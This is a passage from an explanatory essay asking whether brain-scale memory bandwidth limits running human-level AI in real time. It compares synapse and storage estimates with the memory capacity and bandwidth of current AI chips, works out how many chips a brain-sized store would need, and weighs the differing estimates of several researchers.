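# Whether brain-scale hardware can run human-level AI in real time: memory bandwidth, random access and forecasts

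## The argument and the facts about brains and memory it rests on

Forecasts of when computers will match human intelligence often start by estimating how much computing a brain does, then work out when a machine of the same power will be cheap enough to buy. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the best-known of these forecasts, and both counted calculations per second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also counted arithmetic operations in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy.

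A less familiar argument counts memory traffic. A brain stores a great deal and seems to consult its store constantly. A computer keeps most of its data at some distance from the circuits that do the arithmetic, and has to carry the data over before it can use them. If human-level AI (a system able to do the intellectual work that people do) needs a store like the brain's, the carrying may decide when such AI arrives and how fast it thinks. In steps:

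1. Human-level AI needs a store of about the brain's size.
2. It must read much of that store many times a second.
3. Affordable hardware cannot read so much so fast, least of all when the items lie scattered over memory.
4. So human-level AI that runs in real time must wait for better hardware.

People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, denies premise 1 in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of knowledge (corrected to 100 gigabytes in 2024), which an ordinary desktop computer could store. He also doubts premise 2, because most memories seem to lie dormant until something prompts them. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of 2023 could run human-level AI at human speed.

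Jacob Cannell, in a reply to that post, thinks this badly underrates the memory problem, because a graphics card running a brain model would reach its memory limit long before its arithmetic limit. But Cannell's remedy is about a hundred gaming cards, which a small company could buy. So someone could agree that memory is the bottleneck and still deny premise 3, which depends heavily on what "affordable" means.

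Premise 1 also goes beyond the evidence from the brain, which suggests that a brain-sized store is enough for human-level thought, not that much less would fail. Carlsmith's summary of the 2020 report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not the fewest that would do. Even Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, the most formal defence of premises 2 and 3, concedes that AI which does not imitate the brain may avoid the problem altogether.

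### Neurons, synapses and impulses

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, its signalling cells. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that figure to a study of four male brains. A second study used the same technique on five female brains and found about 67 billion. Together, the two studies are compatible with an average anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty matters little here, because the other quantities in the argument are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

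A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical impulse, or spike, down a long fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons, which it contacts at synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect depends on the synapse's strength, or "weight", which changes with experience. Much of what a brain has learned is presumably stored in these weights, so estimates of its storage start from the number of synapses. Carlsmith puts that number at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. From here on, "brain-scale" means about 100 trillion stored connection strengths.

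How often a brain uses these strengths depends on how often its neurons fire. Carlsmith finds an average of 0.1 to 1 impulse per second most plausible. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 1 per second from the brain's energy supply. It assumes that a synaptic event (one impulse arriving at one synapse) uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules. With 10¹⁵ synapses, one impulse per neuron per second then uses 10 watts, roughly the power available to the brain. The calculation determines only the total number of synaptic events, 10¹⁵ a second, so assuming 10¹⁴ synapses would have given ten impulses per neuron per second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites higher averages of 1.5 to 4 per second, within a range from 0.15 to 16.

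At one impulse per second, about 99.9% of neurons are silent in any given millisecond. For a brain-scale network, a program that looks up a connection strength only when an impulse arrives makes around 10¹⁴ look-ups a second, while one that goes through every connection every millisecond makes 10¹⁷. This difference matters for premise 2, because anyone who says that a brain "uses all of its memory all of the time" needs to specify which rate they mean.

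### Parameters, processors and memory

In an artificial neural network, the nearest thing to a synaptic weight is a parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, consist almost entirely of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them and takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite reports that the largest current models have about a trillion or more, so a brain-scale model would be up to a hundred times larger than those. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. For each new token, the processor reads once through all the model's parameters, or through only those the model uses for that token.

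Those parameters have to be stored in memory. Most computers keep their working data in DRAM, which is cheap and has a large capacity but is on separate chips from the processor. AI processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers right beside the processor and connected to it by far more wires than ordinary DRAM. SRAM is faster and is on the processor's own chip, where it takes up space that could otherwise hold arithmetic circuits.

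A memory's bandwidth is the number of bytes it delivers per second, and its latency is the delay between requesting an item and receiving it. HBM has much higher bandwidth than ordinary DRAM but similar latency. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that, among current parts, one HBM stack delivers about 1,640 gigabytes per second and one ordinary DRAM module delivers 51, while both take between 10 and 100 nanoseconds to answer a request. This delay hardly matters for long consecutive runs of data, because the processor can request them well ahead, but it matters a great deal when a program needs small, unpredictable items from all over memory, the "scattered order" of premise 3.

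SRAM is much faster than HBM but holds much less data. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists a Groq chip whose SRAM delivers about 150 terabytes a second, compared with a little over 20 for the HBM of Nvidia's new Rubin processor. But the Groq chip holds half a gigabyte, while the Rubin holds 288 gigabytes. A full rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 gigabytes, so storing a brain's connections at one byte each would take nearly 800 racks. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and Cerebras, the two companies that first built machines on SRAM alone, both had to add external DRAM once language models became too large for their chips.

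### Why operations per second are the wrong measure

The most quoted figure for an AI chip is its arithmetic rate, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Rubin's is about 50 quadrillion, using very short four-bit numbers. Its memory delivers 22 trillion bytes a second, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). At these rates, the chip can do about 2,300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

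Whether that imbalance hurts depends on how much work each byte gives rise to. When a language model writes for one user, it needs each parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. A byte holds two four-bit parameters, so it occasions four operations, and then the chip needs the next byte. The arithmetic circuits are busy for less than 0.2% of the time. Doubling their speed would change almost nothing, while doubling the bandwidth would nearly double the speed of writing. (Serving many users together improves the ratio, because one fetch then does for all of them. A robot or a single simulated brain has nobody to share with.)

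Computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted this problem in 1995 and named it the "memory wall". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates their reasoning with a program that finds 80% of its data in cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If fetching that 20% takes more than five processor cycles, DRAM alone limits the program's speed, however fast the processor does arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues find that the gap has since widened, with the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware growing 60,000-fold over about twenty years and DRAM bandwidth growing 100-fold.

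Estimates in FLOP/s can therefore make the hardware look readier than it is. Carlsmith's report concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. In 2020, ten graphics processors costing about $10,000 each could supply that. A single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, exceeds it. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* puts the H100 at 3×10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers and describes this as similar to the brain. But the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of the roughly 100 terabytes that 100 trillion synapses would probably need.

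Carlsmith deliberately assumes that memory, bandwidth and everything else a computer needs are adequate, and estimates only how much arithmetic is required. Carlsmith calls this choice "a key limitation of this analysis" and warns readers not to infer from the estimates which actual computers could do what a brain does. One of the report's notes shows why. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, simulating a whole brain, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so the program recomputed the brain's wiring at every time step. A count of FLOP/s would include this extra arithmetic but not show that a lack of memory made it necessary.

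Mishra does the sum that Carlsmith leaves out. The bandwidth needed to imitate a brain is at least

B = N × f × F × b

where N is the number of neurons, f their average firing rate, F the number of synapses each one feeds and b the bytes moved per synaptic event. With 86 billion neurons, one impulse per second, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 8 bytes (4 to read the weight, 4 to write the result), B comes to 4.8 petabytes a second. That is about 1,400 times the bandwidth of an H100.

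The factor of 1,400 is not robust, because it depends heavily on the synapse count and the choice of chip. Multiplying 86 billion by 7,000 gives 600 trillion synapses, but elsewhere in the paper Mishra counts 100 trillion. The lower count reduces the requirement to 0.8 petabytes a second, and a Rubin has more than six times the bandwidth of an H100, so the gap falls to about 36. The comparison is also with a single chip, which could not hold all the connections. Premise 3 now rests on Mishra's further point that scattered reads and writes get only 1 to 10% of a graphics processor's rated bandwidth, which would multiply the gap by 10 to 100. Mishra accepts that a cluster of somewhere between ten thousand and a million current processors could overcome the problem by brute force, but objects that it would be impractical.

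### Three meanings of "real time"

The conclusion of the argument concerns AI that runs in real time, and people use the phrase for at least three things.

To a neuroscientist who simulates neural tissue, real time means that one second of simulated activity takes one second to compute. Neurons respond to one another within about a millisecond, so a simulation that moves forward in steps of that length must finish a thousand steps every second. This requirement applies to copies of the brain, and a copy can need vastly more computing power than a machine that does the same job in its own way. Byrnes gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its circuitry faithfully on a PC struggled to reach full speed at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Less faithful emulators were already running the same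 games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

In conversation, real time means keeping up with a human partner. People speak at around 150 words a minute, which is between three and four tokens a second, and they typically begin to answer about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. People typing to a chatbot will wait longer, and Ma and Patterson say such services must respond within seconds or less. Current language models write several times faster than people speak, but many produce a long chain of private reasoning before the first visible word. A model that needs a thousand tokens of reasoning for a one-line reply has to generate hundreds of tokens a second to seem prompt.

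Controlling a moving body sets a stricter time limit, because the surroundings keep changing while the controller works. A person needs about a fifth to a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and can recognise roughly ten images a second, according to Carlsmith. The quickest corrections are faster still. The knee-jerk reflex, which stiffens a suddenly stretched muscle, starts within a few hundredths of a second because its signal travels only to the spinal cord and back. Even in humans, then, the fastest control loop does not use the brain's store of memory, and a machine that had to consult all of its memory before every ankle adjustment would be doing something no person does.

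## How long a machine takes to read its whole memory once

Premise 3 is that affordable hardware cannot read a brain-sized store fast enough. To test this, we can use a measure that Moravec (1998) proposed in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*. He divided a computer's memory by its speed to get a "time constant", which is roughly the time the computer needs to run through its memory once. A machine with one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second (MIPS) has a time constant of one second.

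### Moravec's time constant

Moravec thought that, throughout their history, computers had taken about one second to read their whole memory once. The earliest electronic machines had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million of each, and a supercomputer of 1990 had a billion. He attributed this to customers, who keep asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory.

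He uses the early Macintoshes to show what happens when memory grows relative to processor speed. They all ran at half a MIPS. The first, from 1984, had an eighth of a megabyte, which gives a time constant of 0.25 seconds, and people considered it very fast. The "fat Mac" had half a megabyte (one second) and ran larger programs tolerably. The Mac Plus, with one megabyte (two seconds), was verging on slow, and the Mac Classic, with four megabytes (eight seconds), was intolerable. The Classic seemed slower than the first Mac because its larger memory let owners run bigger programs, which took longer on an equally fast processor.

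This is only loosely constant. It varies by a factor of 32 among the Macintoshes alone, and Moravec acknowledges wider exceptions. Video processors and aircraft controllers have many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes for each MIPS.

He also thought that the brain fits the ratio. One byte for each of 100 trillion synapses gives 100 million megabytes. He estimated the brain's speed from the retina. A robot-vision program could do the retina's work at about 1,000 MIPS, and the brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS. At that speed, reading the whole memory once would again take one second. But either number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the agreement may be luck. The 100 million MIPS is also the speed of a computer that could stand in for a brain, so the one second describes that computer, not how often neurons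 use their synapses.

### One time constant becomes two

Dividing a machine's memory by its instructions per second gives the time to read that memory only if the processor can fetch a byte about as quickly as it can carry out an instruction. AI chips now do arithmetic much faster than they fetch bytes, so there are two ratios to calculate, memory divided by arithmetic speed and memory divided by bandwidth.

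NVIDIA lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. It advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic, but Patel and Singh warn that headline rates usually assume half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Without that assumption, they put the H100 at about 990 trillion, or roughly 10¹⁵.

- Memory over arithmetic: 80 gigabytes ÷ 10¹⁵ operations a second = about 80 microseconds.
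- Memory over bandwidth: 80 gigabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes a second = about 24 milliseconds.

The second figure, the full-read time, is 300 times the first. The H100 can read its whole memory 42 times a second, whereas applying Moravec's ratio to its arithmetic speed would give 12,000. The factor of 300 is also the number of operations the chip can do while it fetches one byte.

### Full-read times of real chips

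The same division works for any chip whose maker publishes its memory size and bandwidth. NVIDIA and AMD publish both figures for their graphics processors, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives them for Google's newest AI chips. Trainium3 is Amazon's chip. The last four rows are SRAM designs from Groq and Cerebras. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other makers cut into many chips. A press release carried by AI Infra Summit (2026) describes the latest version.

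| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Full-read time | Full reads per second | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.04 | 39 ms | 25 | NVIDIA |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 24 ms | 42 | NVIDIA |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 | 29 ms | 34 | Patel and Singh |
| MI300X | 192 GB | 5.3 | 36 ms | 28 | Patel and Singh |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8 | 24 ms | 42 | Patel and Singh |
| Ironwood TPU | 192 GB | 7.37 | 26 ms | 38 | Patel and Singh |
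| Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 | 29 ms | 34 | Patel and Singh |
| TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 | 33 ms | 30 | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 | 15 ms | 67 | NVIDIA |
| MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 | 19 ms | 54 | AMD |
| Groq LPU v1 | 0.23 GB | 80 | 2.9 µs | 350,000 | Patel and Singh |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 | 3.3 µs | 300,000 | NVIDIA |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 | 2.1 µs | 480,000 | Patel and Singh |
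| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 43,200 | 1.0 µs | 980,000 | AI Infra Summit |

All the HBM chips take between 15 and 40 milliseconds to read their whole memory once. From the A100 of 2020 to the Rubin of 2026, bandwidth grew more than ninefold, but memory also grew 3.6-fold, so the full-read time fell only from 39 to 15 milliseconds. (The Rubin time uses the 19.2 terabytes a second that NVIDIA now lists. Jon Peddie Research had reported up to 22, which would give 13 milliseconds.) According to AMD, its MI455X has 1.5 times the memory and about 2.9 times the bandwidth of the previous generation's MI355X, which roughly halves the full-read time.

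A chip with a longer full-read time is not necessarily worse. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more bandwidth, but it takes 29 milliseconds to read its whole memory, compared with 24 for the H100, because it has much more memory. It could read 80 gigabytes, the H100's capacity, in 17 milliseconds. As with the Mac Classic, the full-read time applies only when the memory is full, and it doesn't have to be. Google Cloud says that the forthcoming TPU 8i Max will have double the bandwidth of the TPU 8i. That would halve the full-read time if the memory stayed at 288 gigabytes, or leave it at 33 milliseconds if the memory doubled too.

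The SRAM designs are thousands of times faster, though for Groq this is mostly because its memory is so small. Small capacity explains less of the Cerebras wafer's speed, since the wafer holds more than half as much as an H100 and reads it all in a microsecond. The Turbo version is the existing wafer engine with more power and a faster clock, which doubled its performance, according to Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*.

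### How many chips a brain-sized store needs

None of these processors could hold 100 terabytes, the size of a brain-scale store at one byte per connection. Each added chip brings its own bandwidth as well as memory, so a machine with a thousand times as much memory need not take a thousand times as long to read it.

Identical chips reading their full memories in parallel take the same time as one chip, because total memory and total bandwidth both grow in proportion to the number of chips. Manufacturers' specifications for large systems are consistent with this. By AMD's figures, a rack of 72 MI455X chips has 31 terabytes of memory and 1.67 petabytes a second of bandwidth, so a full read takes 19 milliseconds, the same as for one chip. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubins work out at 12 petabytes of memory and 800 petabytes a second of bandwidth, which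 gives a full-read time of 15 milliseconds.

Enlarging the store therefore costs chips but not time. Reading it more often than a full chip can manage also costs chips, because each must then hold less. A machine has to meet both demands, so:

chips needed = the larger of (store ÷ memory per chip) and (store × full reads per second ÷ bandwidth per chip)

The number of chips needed for memory size equals the number needed for bandwidth when the required rate matches how often a chip can read its full memory, which is 42 times a second for the H100. Below that rate, memory size determines how many chips to buy, and reading more often doesn't require more chips. Above it, the number depends on bandwidth and doubles when the required rate doubles.

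Holding 100 terabytes takes 1,250 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Together they can read about 4.2 petabytes a second, or all 100 terabytes about 42 times a second. One or two H100s would be enough to meet Carlsmith's estimate for arithmetic alone.

Suppose a program has to read every connection once a millisecond, as a simple brain simulation might. Reading 100 terabytes a thousand times a second requires a bandwidth of 100 petabytes a second, or about 30,000 H100s at 3.35 terabytes a second each. Each H100 would hold only 3.3 gigabytes, leaving 96% of its memory empty. The other designs compare as follows.

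| Chip | Chips needed to hold 100 TB | Full reads per second with that number | Chips needed for 1,000 reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,250 | 42 | 30,000 |
| Rubin | 350 | 67 | 5,200 |
| MI455X | 230 | 54 | 4,300 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 2,300 | 980,000 | 2,300 |

At a thousand full reads of memory a second, HBM chips are limited by bandwidth and SRAM chips by capacity. Three Cerebras wafers, which use SRAM, would have enough bandwidth, but it takes 2,300 to hold the data.

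Patel and Singh give a rough price of $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100, so the 1,250 chips would cost $31 million to $38 million and the 30,000 would cost $750 million to $900 million, before networking, buildings and electricity. Either sum is too much for a single robot or a small laboratory, but a large AI company could pay it. The 40,000 Rubins in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design could read a 100-terabyte store about 8,000 times a second, so premise 3 fails if it means that no one could assemble the bandwidth for orderly reading.

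### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts bytes moving from each chip's memory into that same chip. It works when a chip can process its own data and send only small results to other chips, as when it multiplies its share of the parameters by incoming numbers and sends out the sums. If the stored data must move between chips, the links between them limit the speed, and these are much slower than the memory. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes a second but exchanges data with its neighbours at 3. A forum post, *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, makes this comparison for 256 H100-type boards, using an early bandwidth figure of 1.9 terabytes a second. Each board can scan its own memory 24 times a second, so all 256 working in parallel can scan their combined memory at the same rate. If all the data must cross the links, the rate drops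 to just under three times a second.

Even small results take time to arrive. According to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), this delay can be as long as the computing time on conventional systems when few users share the machine. Cerebras sells an alternative to those systems, so it has an interest in making this claim.

Chips may also be unable to read at the same time. Many neural networks consist of layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. If every chip holds different layers, each chip has to wait for the previous one to finish. Cerebras spreads its largest models over wafers this way. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* gives a delay of two microseconds from one wafer to the next. If a brain-scale network were spread over 2,300 wafers, each would take one microsecond to read its memory and two to pass on its output, so the whole chain would take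 about seven milliseconds. One input could then make about 145 passes a second, compared with the 980,000 in the table. Other inputs could follow close behind and keep the wafers busy, which would help a company serve many customers but would not make a single robot respond faster. Splitting every layer across all the chips would let them read simultaneously again, but it requires far more traffic between them.

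Writing to memory also uses bandwidth. A system that adjusts each connection strength whenever it reads it moves twice as many bytes, so the 1,250 H100s would make 21 passes a second instead of 42. Language models don't change their parameters while they generate text, but for every new token they reread a key-value cache, which holds data about the text so far. Patel and Singh calculate that in a model built like GPT-3, the cache for 128,000 tokens would fill 618 gigabytes, more than the 350 gigabytes of parameters. Newer models have much more compact caches, but these still count toward the "store" in the rule.

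The most important factor this calculation leaves out is probably the order of the reads. The bandwidths on data sheets are for streaming, in which the memory delivers long consecutive runs of data. If scattered access gets only 1 to 10% of that bandwidth, as Mishra estimates, the 1,250 H100s would take between about a quarter of a second and two and a half seconds to read their 100 terabytes once.

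## How much a human-level system must store and how often it must read it

The chip counts so far are based on a store of 100 terabytes. Estimates of how much a human-level AI must store differ by a factor of 250,000, and estimates of how many times a second it must read that store also differ. Depending on the estimates used, the hardware needed ranges from one gaming card to more than a million data-centre chips.

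### Three estimates

The largest estimate comes from a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong by a computer engineer who works on self-driving cars. The engineer takes the brain's memory to be 2.5 petabytes (2,500 terabytes). Any neuron may receive a burst of impulses at any moment, so a computer doing the brain's job would have to read all of that memory at every time step, about 1,000 times a second. That requires a bandwidth of 2.5 exabytes (2.5 million terabytes) a second. An Nvidia A100 reads about 2 terabytes a second, so the machine would need 1.25 million of them. The engineer thinks human-level AI is possible and offers the number as a reason nobody had built it yet.

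The comment also prices the machine at about $249 billion, assuming that each A100 costs $199,000. This looks like a mistake, because $199,000 was the launch price in May 2020 of Nvidia's DGX A100, a server containing eight of the chips. An eighth of that is just under $25,000, which is also the price another engineer gives for one A100 in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. At that price, the 1.25 million chips would cost about $31 billion.

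Steven Byrnes, who wrote that post, has the smallest estimate of the three. He considers an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after researchers have learned how to build one, and estimates that it would need 10 gigabytes of storage or less. The gaming card he has in mind, an RTX 4090, reads about 1 terabyte a second, so it could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. He gives a 75% probability that a 2023 gaming PC could run such an AI at human speed, and 85% that a high-end 2033 gaming PC could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. In 2024 he raised the storage estimate to 100 gigabytes, which the same card could read only ten times a second, but left both probabilities unchanged.

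Jacob Cannell agrees with Byrnes that a brain handles about 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, but thinks a graphics card would have to fetch about one byte for each event. That would require 100 terabytes a second, the combined bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s.

| Estimate | Store | Reads per second | Bandwidth | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 2.5 PB | 1,000 | 2.5 million TB/s | 1.25 million A100s |
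| Cannell | 100 TB | about 1 | 100 TB/s | 100 RTX 4090s |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 100 | 1 TB/s | one RTX 4090 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | 10 | 1 TB/s | one RTX 4090 |

The engineer's bandwidth figure is 2.5 million times Byrnes's. The size of the store accounts for a factor of 250,000 (using Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes), and the rate of reading for only a factor of ten. The factor of ten is a little misleading, because Byrnes's 100 reads a second is the rate the card could manage, and he doesn't claim that thinking requires that many.

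The hardware in two of the rows also has too little memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so Byrnes's revised store of 100 gigabytes would need five cards. Cannell's hundred cards hold 2.4 terabytes, or about a fifth of a bit for each of 100 trillion synapses. At one byte per synapse, the store would need about 4,200 cards, which would have 42 times the bandwidth Cannell asks for. According to Byrnes, Cannell has argued elsewhere that training a human-level AI would take about a thousand graphics processors because of memory, which is closer to the number needed to hold the store.

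The low estimate has practical consequences, which is partly why Byrnes made it. If a gaming PC is enough, governments can't prevent dangerous AI by controlling large data centres. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a forum post from May 2026, still cites Byrnes among those who think a high-end personal computer could probably run human-level AI.

### How many bytes a synapse needs

The 2.5-petabyte figure has a weak origin. It comes from *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, the psychologist Paul Reber's 2010 answer to a magazine reader. Reber assumes one billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, though the brain has about 86 times as many neurons. He then says that neurons combine to store many memories at once, which raises the brain's capacity to around 2.5 petabytes, but he gives no calculation. He warns that the true capacity is hard to work out because nobody knows how to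 measure the size of a memory.

An engineer on LessWrong divides Reber's 2.5-petabyte estimate of the brain's storage capacity by 86 trillion connections, a more realistic count than Reber's one trillion, and gets 29 bytes per synapse. Reber's count would give 2,500 bytes per synapse, and neither figure is a measurement.

The more common figure of 100 terabytes also assumes one byte per connection, which people rarely defend. The Dish's *The Human Mind's Raw Capacity* (2012) quotes a summary that puts most estimates between 10 and 100 terabytes. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 100 trillion "data points", then calls these 100 terabytes.

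Neuroscientists have since found a way to check the one-byte figure. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a piece of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, from electron microscope images. Sometimes one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses had the same history of signals, so they ought to have grown to the same size, and any difference indicates how precisely the brain can set a synapse's size. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* puts the difference at about 8%, which allows for 26 distinguishable sizes. Because a synapse's size closely tracks its strength, the strength can carry about 4.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 26), a little over half a byte.

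Storing 4.7 bits in each of the 100 trillion synapses mentioned in the article comes to 59 terabytes, not the roughly one petabyte that the magazine reports. The magazine also says this finding raised the brain's estimated capacity tenfold, but the increase is threefold, because researchers had previously distinguished three sizes of synapse, which is 1.6 bits. A later comparison of mammals, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023), found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, which would give a human brain 24 to 43 terabytes.

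One byte is therefore more than enough for a synapse's strength. But a program that copies the brain must also be able to find which neurons each synapse connects. An address that picks out one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or 5 bytes in practice. Strength and address together take 6 bytes per synapse, which raises the total to 600 terabytes. The engineer's 29 bytes include such an address, along with variables that track a synapse's recent activity for learning. Addresses can be shorter when most connections are local, and a program can leave them out if it can recompute the wiring from a rule, as Izhikevich's did.

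The wiring may also be part of what a brain has learned. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) puts the upper limit on the information in a synapse's strength at the logarithm of the number of possible strengths, and the limit for its location at the logarithm of the number of places where it could have grown. A synapse with a thousand possible targets could store about ten bits by its location alone, twice what Bartol and colleagues found in synapse size. These limits apply to an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse, but a brain has to recover its memories from the firing of neurons.

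More detailed copies of the brain need even more memory. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that storing a human brain would take anywhere from 5×10¹⁵ bits (625 terabytes) to about 10²⁸ bits, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also estimates the memory for a moderately complex copy, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and each synapse changes temporarily with use. Holding it would take a cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when the report was written and therefore about 8 petabytes of memory. Such a copy could not form new long-term memories, because the estimate leaves out lasting changes in synapses.

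So 2.5 petabytes is a reasonable size for a fairly detailed copy of a brain, even though Reber's method of estimating it was poor. Zanichelli and colleagues list the supercomputer El Capitan with over 5.4 petabytes of HBM, more than twice that much. We can't tell from these figures whether an AI that thinks as well as a person needs close to 2.5 petabytes.

### How much a person has learned

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, tried to measure human memory from test scores instead of synapse counts. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would improve their scores. He compared their scores with those of people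 who had never seen the material, to separate memory from intelligent guessing. He then converted the difference into bits and divided it by the time spent studying.

The rate was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone learning for 16 hours a day over 70 years would accumulate about 370 megabytes, in line with the "few hundred megabytes" that Merkle reports. Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten.

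Landauer's estimate is probably too low for what an AI would have to store. As Merkle points out, Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. His comparison between groups also leaves out everything both groups already knew, including how to see, read and understand speech. In the Scientific American article, Reber says a brain's information includes how to speak, move and feel as well as facts and faces, and he thinks it almost impossible to put a number on the total.

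Byrnes tries to cover some of this by comparing people with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it contains about 100 times as much as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and everything else people write about. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take about a gigabyte. He thinks it occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second, 50 times Landauer's rate, would accumulate that amount in 25 years.

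The estimate is probably weakest where it extrapolates from a tenth of the cortex to the whole. The rest of the cortex deals largely with sight, sound and movement, which may need more or less storage for the same area. Byrnes answers that engineers have already built decent programs for speech, vision and robot control, and he believes all of them would compress to less than a gigabyte. A commenter on the post also objects that using GPT-3 as the starting point assumes a language model of 2022 already stored everything that human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because language models have improved greatly since then and the largest are still about a hundred times smaller than brain-scale.

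A human-level system also needs some minimum amount of memory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, has suggested that a superintelligence could probably program a 286, a processor from 1982, to think at a human level. Byrnes doubts it, because a 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory and the world seems too complicated to fit into that. A processor that slow also couldn't work out the missing knowledge afresh whenever it was needed.

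Byrnes revised his figure from 10 gigabytes to "100 gigabytes or less" after a commenter raised the case of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books or more, nearly word for word. The commenter counted a megabyte per book, or 9 gigabytes in total, and said that tests had shown Peek to recall over 95%. Byrnes reckons that that much ordinary English prose would compress to about 3 gigabytes. But Peek had also memorised telephone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows whether he stored words or pictures of pages.

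If the reports about Peek are right, even 3 gigabytes is about eight times Landauer's total for a lifetime, so two bits a second can't be the limit for every brain. But Peek's memory has little bearing on premise 1, which is about what human-level AI needs, because nearly everyone who does intellectual work does it without having memorised 9,000 books. The commenter adds that Peek seemed to draw fewer connections between what he had read than one might expect.

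### Why a brain might need more synapses than information

Spreading 10 gigabytes over 100 trillion synapses gives each synapse about a thousandth of a bit, while the microscope studies suggest each could hold two to five bits. Byrnes has to explain why a brain would leave so much of that capacity unused.

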